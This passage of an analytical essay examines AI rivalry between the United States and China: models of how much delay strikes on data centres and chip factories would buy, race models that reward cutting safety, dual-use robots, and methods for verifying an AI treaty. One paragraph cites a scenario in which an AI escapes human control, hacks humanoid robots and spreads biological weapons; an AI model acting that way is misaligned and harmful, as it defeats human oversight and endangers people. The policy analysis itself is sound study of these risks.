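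In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney ask whether any state could get far enough ahead to justify such measures, given that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. The size of C_m depends on the answer, which the evidence up to 2026 doesn't settle. Deterrence also requires leaders to take the possibility of such a lead seriously. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, gives the argument's first premise a probability of about 70 per cent, partly because Chinese officials may dismiss talk of decisive advantages as futuristic speculation.

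### How much time would strikes buy?

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long physical attacks on computing equipment would delay superintelligence. It forecasts when each country would reach the effective compute needed (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms), with and without an attack. The forecasts draw on Epoch AI's data on large data centres and AI Futures Project's model of software progress. In the model, China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14 per cent and falls to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, as other countries restrict its access to chips. The model assumes that the victim keeps building data centres on schedule, which may be optimistic, since investors would hesitate to fund data centres that might also be attacked.

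| What the attacker destroys | Effect on the victim |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| The main chip factories in Taiwan and China | Almost ten times the delay at best, but little if the attack comes late |
| Both | Not much more delay at its peak, but still useful in a later attack |
| Both, and then 90 per cent of new compute every month | The longest delay |

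The first result is surprising, but the rapid growth in the stock of chips explains it. For example, a country with 100 units of compute might normally have 250 after a year and 625 after two. If an attack destroys 90 units but leaves the chip factories alone, the country has 160 units after one year and 535 after two, which is only about 14 per cent less than it would have had without the attack.

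In the model, attacks in the last year before superintelligence gained at most three years. Earlier attacks could gain more, with an overall range of roughly one to five years, but the attacker would have less proof that the danger was real. Even these attacks would mean hitting several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons. That is fewer than the hundreds Mazarr mentions, though a single site may contain several buildings that the attacker has to destroy separately.

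The victim could also make better use of its surviving compute. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of it to the country's leading AI company, which stops serving customers and does only AI research. This almost cancels the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip factories. After an attack on the factories alone, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. A blockade of Taiwan meant to slow American AI might likewise leave the leading American company with more compute.

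If strikes only delay a programme, the decision rule has to change. Let *q* be the share of the loss that an attack would actually prevent. The threshold becomes

p > C_f ÷ (C_f + q × C_m)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and *q* is one-third, the threshold rises from 10 to 25 per cent. A state would therefore need considerably better evidence to justify a strike that delayed the danger by a few years than one that ended it.

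Such attacks would also be nearly useless against a hidden project to adapt robot software, because the attacker could destroy most of a country's data centres and still miss the one room containing the project's 290 chips.

### Races that reward cutting corners

States can also harm each other by accident. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

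In the harshest version, teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Two teams race, each equally likely to have any skill level from 0 to 1, and both teams know both levels. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety level above 0.2, the follower can win by cutting its own safety further. The leader therefore settles on 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.9, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster would be 10 per cent.

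Knowing less can make the same race safer. If neither team knows any skill level, including its own, both settle on a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Cutting safety further would add more risk than the extra chance of winning is worth. If both teams know both skill levels, the average lead is one-third and the average risk is 67 per cent. This information lowers the risk when the lead is wide, but raises it so much in close races that the average risk is higher.

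Wrong information can be worse still. If the leader is 0.6 ahead but thinks the gap is 0.2, it will accept an 80 per cent chance of disaster instead of 40 per cent. The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb in 1944 also overestimated their rival, but they accepted much less risk. When some of them worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent.

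Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that more teams and greater hostility could increase the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Most had no chance of building the first AGI, so the race is less crowded than the count suggests.

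Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revisit the effect of information with a more flexible model. States again trade safety for speed, and may know nobody's abilities, only their own or everyone's. The important difference is that being slightly ahead doesn't guarantee victory. It only makes victory more likely, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. One common way to write this is

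chance of winning = xᵏ ÷ (xᵏ + yᵏ)

where *x* and *y* are the two states' performance and *k* is the decisiveness. A state that performs 10 per cent better than its rival wins 52 per cent of the time if *k* is 1 and 99 per cent of the time if *k* is 50. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in effect assume the most decisive race possible, in which the smallest lead wins everything and there is always a strong temptation to cut safety a little more.

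Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead counts for more. They also find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. The United States and China are so close that more accurate intelligence might well make them race harder if they also thought a small lead would be decisive. Evidence that small leads don't decide much would be safer to share.

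Formal models assume that states calculate carefully, but people often don't. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) asked people to choose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, with three different levels of maximum risk. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another formal model, is more reassuring about states that are only moderately hostile, because the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. A government has more advisers than a volunteer in an experiment, but its voters and generals may hate to lose.

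### Why robots make intentions harder to read

Learning robots make false alarms more likely because the same factory and software can serve civilian or military purposes, so a rival that sees the factory cannot tell what its owner intends. A plant that makes humanoids for warehouses can supply an army without changing its production line. Software that lets a robot search a collapsed building for survivors would also help it search a building held by enemy troops.

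A fleet of robots may need only a software update to be ready for war, whereas most industries take long enough to convert that rivals get some warning. A car factory, for example, needs new tools and weeks or months of work before it can make tanks, and rivals may learn of the change from satellite images or suppliers. Even an honest government would struggle to prove that its robots were harmless, because the fleet's owner could install military software the day after foreign inspectors had examined every machine. A nervous rival might therefore want to act while the fleet was still small.

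A state that suspects its rival's robots are a military fleet might sabotage their software, because a single corrupted update could disable thousands of machines without a missile strike. But some of those machines would be in hospitals, ports and private homes. If they dropped patients or blocked ambulances, the rival might mistake the sabotage for an attack on its people. An attacker that took this risk seriously would set C_f much higher and wait for better evidence.

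A large fleet of civilian robots could alarm other countries even if they trusted its owner. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI escapes human control, hacks humanoid robots and uses them to spread biological weapons. Today's robots are too clumsy for that, but a rival worried about future ones could see the robots in a well-meaning neighbour's warehouses as a danger.

Robots give governments more time to react than software alone does, because a robot army can grow only as fast as factories build machines. So a state that suspects a rival has a robot programme can usually spend another month looking for evidence without losing much.

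## Could inspections and agreements reveal a hidden programme?

Inspectors could learn a good deal about a data centre that a state had declared, but they might never find an undeclared one. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, has to cover both, because a state could show inspectors its declared sites and do the forbidden work elsewhere.

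Much of the detailed work on this subject comes from researchers at MIRI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the possible methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing research the treaty would ban. Because MIRI wants such a halt, it has a reason to present verification as workable, so its researchers' doubts are more persuasive than their optimism.

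### Checking declared data centres

The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors could enforce these limits at a known site through what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of every job its chips run, and inspectors test whether it is accurate. They then check that any unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

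A cheat would not need much unexplained time. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours

A site with 10,000 chips can provide 24 million chip-hours in 100 days. The run would use less than 3 per cent of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than 97 per cent to rule it out.

Inspectors could test the register by repeating a random sample of the jobs and checking whether the results match. If 3 per cent of the entries are false, 100 repeats will catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If only 0.3 per cent are false, the chance falls to 26 per cent. The jobs contain the owner's code and weights, so the repeats would have to run in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them.

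Inspectors cannot tell from a power meter what code is running, but training and answering customers' requests can look different on it. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while customers' requests rise and fall during the day. However, a state could disguise a training run with useless calculations. Inspectors would do better if they could see the code for a while and learn what each kind of job looks like on the meter.

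Limits on network traffic are more promising. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens a second, a group would send out about 4 megabits of text a second, so a limit of 10 megabits a second would not affect customers. Groups that tried to work together to train a model with a trillion weights would have to exchange about 2 terabytes after each step, which would take more than 18 days under that limit.

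Inspectors could also visit the site, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. Alternatively, a server could check a chip's location remotely by sending it a signal and timing the reply. A reply within 5 milliseconds means that the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the server by optical fibre. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place.

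The table gives Scher and Thiergart's view of how ready each method was in November 2024.

| Method | What it would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | That declared chips are still there | Possible at once, if states admit inspectors |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs chips that better resist tampering |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | That the register is true | Needs a data centre both sides trust, "a tall order" |
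| Power metering | Whether the chips are training a model | Difficult against a state that disguises its work |
| Limits on network traffic | That groups of chips cannot train together | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor beside each chip | That the chip's memory matches the declared job | One version could be ready in under two years |
| Testing a model in a protected part of a chip | That the owner has not swapped the model | Basic versions soon, but perhaps not secure against a state |

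They conclude that the vast majority of methods need years of research, though inspectors with enough physical access could often manage without the missing technology. Scher cites a precedent for permanent access: regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way.

### Finding undeclared sites

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, because a state could spread its training over many inconspicuous sites. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each one from the factory. The draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, together outside a monitored facility. The coalition would use sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data and spies to look for existing chips,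 and would have to find those that smugglers had already moved.

Very small sites would probably escape detection. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He calls a cluster that small "effectively undetectable". But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to overtake the leaders would need more chips and be easier to find.

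The remaining methods depend on people. Scher ranks them by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, with whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence gathering, interviews and international search warrants. Lie detectors and sting operations come last. The CIA and the NSA require all their staff to take lie-detector tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable.

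A protected channel would let someone inside a secret project report it anonymously and safely. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets and pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Treaty members would have to fund the rewards themselves, because they would be unlikely to collect a fine from a government hiding a weapons programme. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

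Larger projects are more likely to have a whistleblower. If each person on a project has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 63 per cent with 200 staff (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) and under 10 per cent with 20.

Interviews could reach people who would never volunteer information. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable AI. An inspector who held ten interviews a week for 45 weeks would see 450 people a year, so 44 inspectors could see about 20,000 researchers. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of one of that country's officials.

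The same convention lets a member demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used this right to a challenge inspection. It may still discourage cheating, but nobody knows how a powerful state would respond to a demand. For AI, even a day's notice could be too much, because the staff of a secret laboratory could copy a robot model to a memory stick and wipe the computers. In a chemical plant, by contrast, residue may remain in the pipes. Removing every notebook and email from the laboratory would be harder, so Scher also proposes warrants to search files, approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted.

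Spying would continue under any treaty. Since SALT I in 1972, nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow have allowed each side to watch the other with satellites and similar means, and have forbidden either side to interfere with that monitoring. Members of an AI treaty could accept the same rule and pool what they found. They would probably share less than they knew, because a precise tip can expose the agent who supplied it.

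Scher also expects a legal ban to cut work on the most advanced AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The estimate is plausible for companies and universities, which usually obey the law, but we can infer little from it about a secret state programme, whose staff would have their government's permission.

### Showing enough, but not too much

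All these checks give a rival information that could also help it attack. A map of data centres is a list of targets, and the code that proves a model harmless may also show how to break it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Let *t* be the amount an inspection reveals. The other side needs to see at least *t*₁ to be convinced that the host is complying, and the host can show at most *t*₂ before it puts its own security at risk. An agreement is possible only if

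*t*₁ ≤ *t*₂

Cold War limits on missile launchers met this condition, because satellites could count silos without anyone entering them. Coe and Vaynman cite Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as a case that did not, because its government feared that whatever inspectors learned would help its enemies attack.

Several of the proposed AI tools would lower *t*₁ by giving the same assurance while revealing less. A secure processor might report only whether a chip was doing its declared job. Scher suggests an AI could read all of a company's code and tell human inspectors only about violations. Both governments would then have to trust that nobody had tampered with the AI. Scher and colleagues still list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their treaty.

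### What inspectors could count in a robot programme

A military robot programme would be especially hard to inspect, because so little of it is both visible and suspicious. For example, training a model with 5 billion weights, like π0.7, on 10,000 hours of robot recordings (1.8 trillion tokens) would take

6 × 5 × 10⁹ × 1.8 × 10¹² = 5.4 × 10²² FLOP

The draft treaty would require approval for this run, but it also lets anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Those chips could finish the run in 98 days, with no inspector present to detect that it was unapproved. Limits on traffic between groups of chips at a declared site would not prevent the run either, because a single group of 128 chips could finish it in 12 days without exchanging data with the others.

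Interviews would also work less well than they would for the most advanced AI. More people have the skills to adapt an existing model, so inspectors could not limit interviews to 20,000 people. If they had to cover 10 million software engineers, they would need about 22,000 interviewers instead of 44.

Inspectors could at least count robots by visiting factories, checking serial numbers and comparing output with purchases of ball screws. But a treaty that limited how many robots armed forces own would do little if a government could convert civilian robots to military use with a software update.

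To show that its robots had not learned to clear buildings, a state would have to let inspectors test the software. A test can reveal a skill, but it cannot rule out that a different instruction would bring out a worse one. Testing would also show what makes the robots fail, such as smoke or an unfamiliar door handle, and an enemy could use that knowledge against the whole fleet. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, verifying compliance would require a lot of transparency, but the state could safely allow only a little.

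A ban on fitting weapons to humanoids would be easier to check, because weapons are visible at exercises and on captured machines. It would not cover humanoids used for scouting or supply work, or the software itself, and an army could fit the weapons after a war began.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The public record of the talks between the United States and China contains no plan for inspections. In September 2026 the two governments held a dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations for the first time, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported by Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. After a summit that month, both announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements from the White House and China's State Council, which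 differ mainly in that the White House called AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

The next exchange was due by the end of November. The commentary account 玉渊谭天, which has links to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that it expected the exchange to cover how to grade risks, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and how to involve other countries. The list includes neither inspections nor military systems. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November, but public reports do not show whether it took place or produced anything. In early December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a Free Press Journal article that draws on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear.

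The channel still needs working rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. The channel would not reveal a secret programme, because each government would decide what to report. It could help prevent a false alarm, for example if a fault sent one country's robots across a border and the other suspected an attack.

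Military AI came up when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said more generally that AI should remain under human control and named no limits on military systems (the Czech site Volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower promise, that humans would decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

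None of these accounts mentions robots. Bessent's wording could cover a robot assault on a city, but probably not a single humanoid that shoots a guard. Volny.centrum.cz also asks whether one person's approval of a whole operation would be enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

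### Is it too early for a treaty?

Few specialists expect a treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as US-China relations allow. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep competing. Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the Chinese government on AI, told a December forum that "development is paramount".

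There is also a technical case for waiting to sign a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, so any fixed limit would allow more capable systems over time. Governments that signed now might expose their secrets to enforce a limit that was soon out of date.

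Governments have reason to prepare verification tools now because most take years to develop. If a serious accident made both governments want a treaty, they could not build a trusted data centre or redesign the world's chips in a few weeks. Until then, factories would have gone on selling untracked chips. Scher and Thiergart want early work on secure processors, chip tracking and trusted data centres, and note that good verification has helped bring about past agreements. A government could also use many of the same tools to regulate its own companies.

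The arguments for waiting are mostly about signing a treaty, so they are weak objections to research that commits nobody to one. But research on chips would do little to expose a small robot programme, which could stay within the 16-chip limit. A protected channel for whistleblowers is more useful for that. It needs no new technology, and one country can open it without the other's consent.
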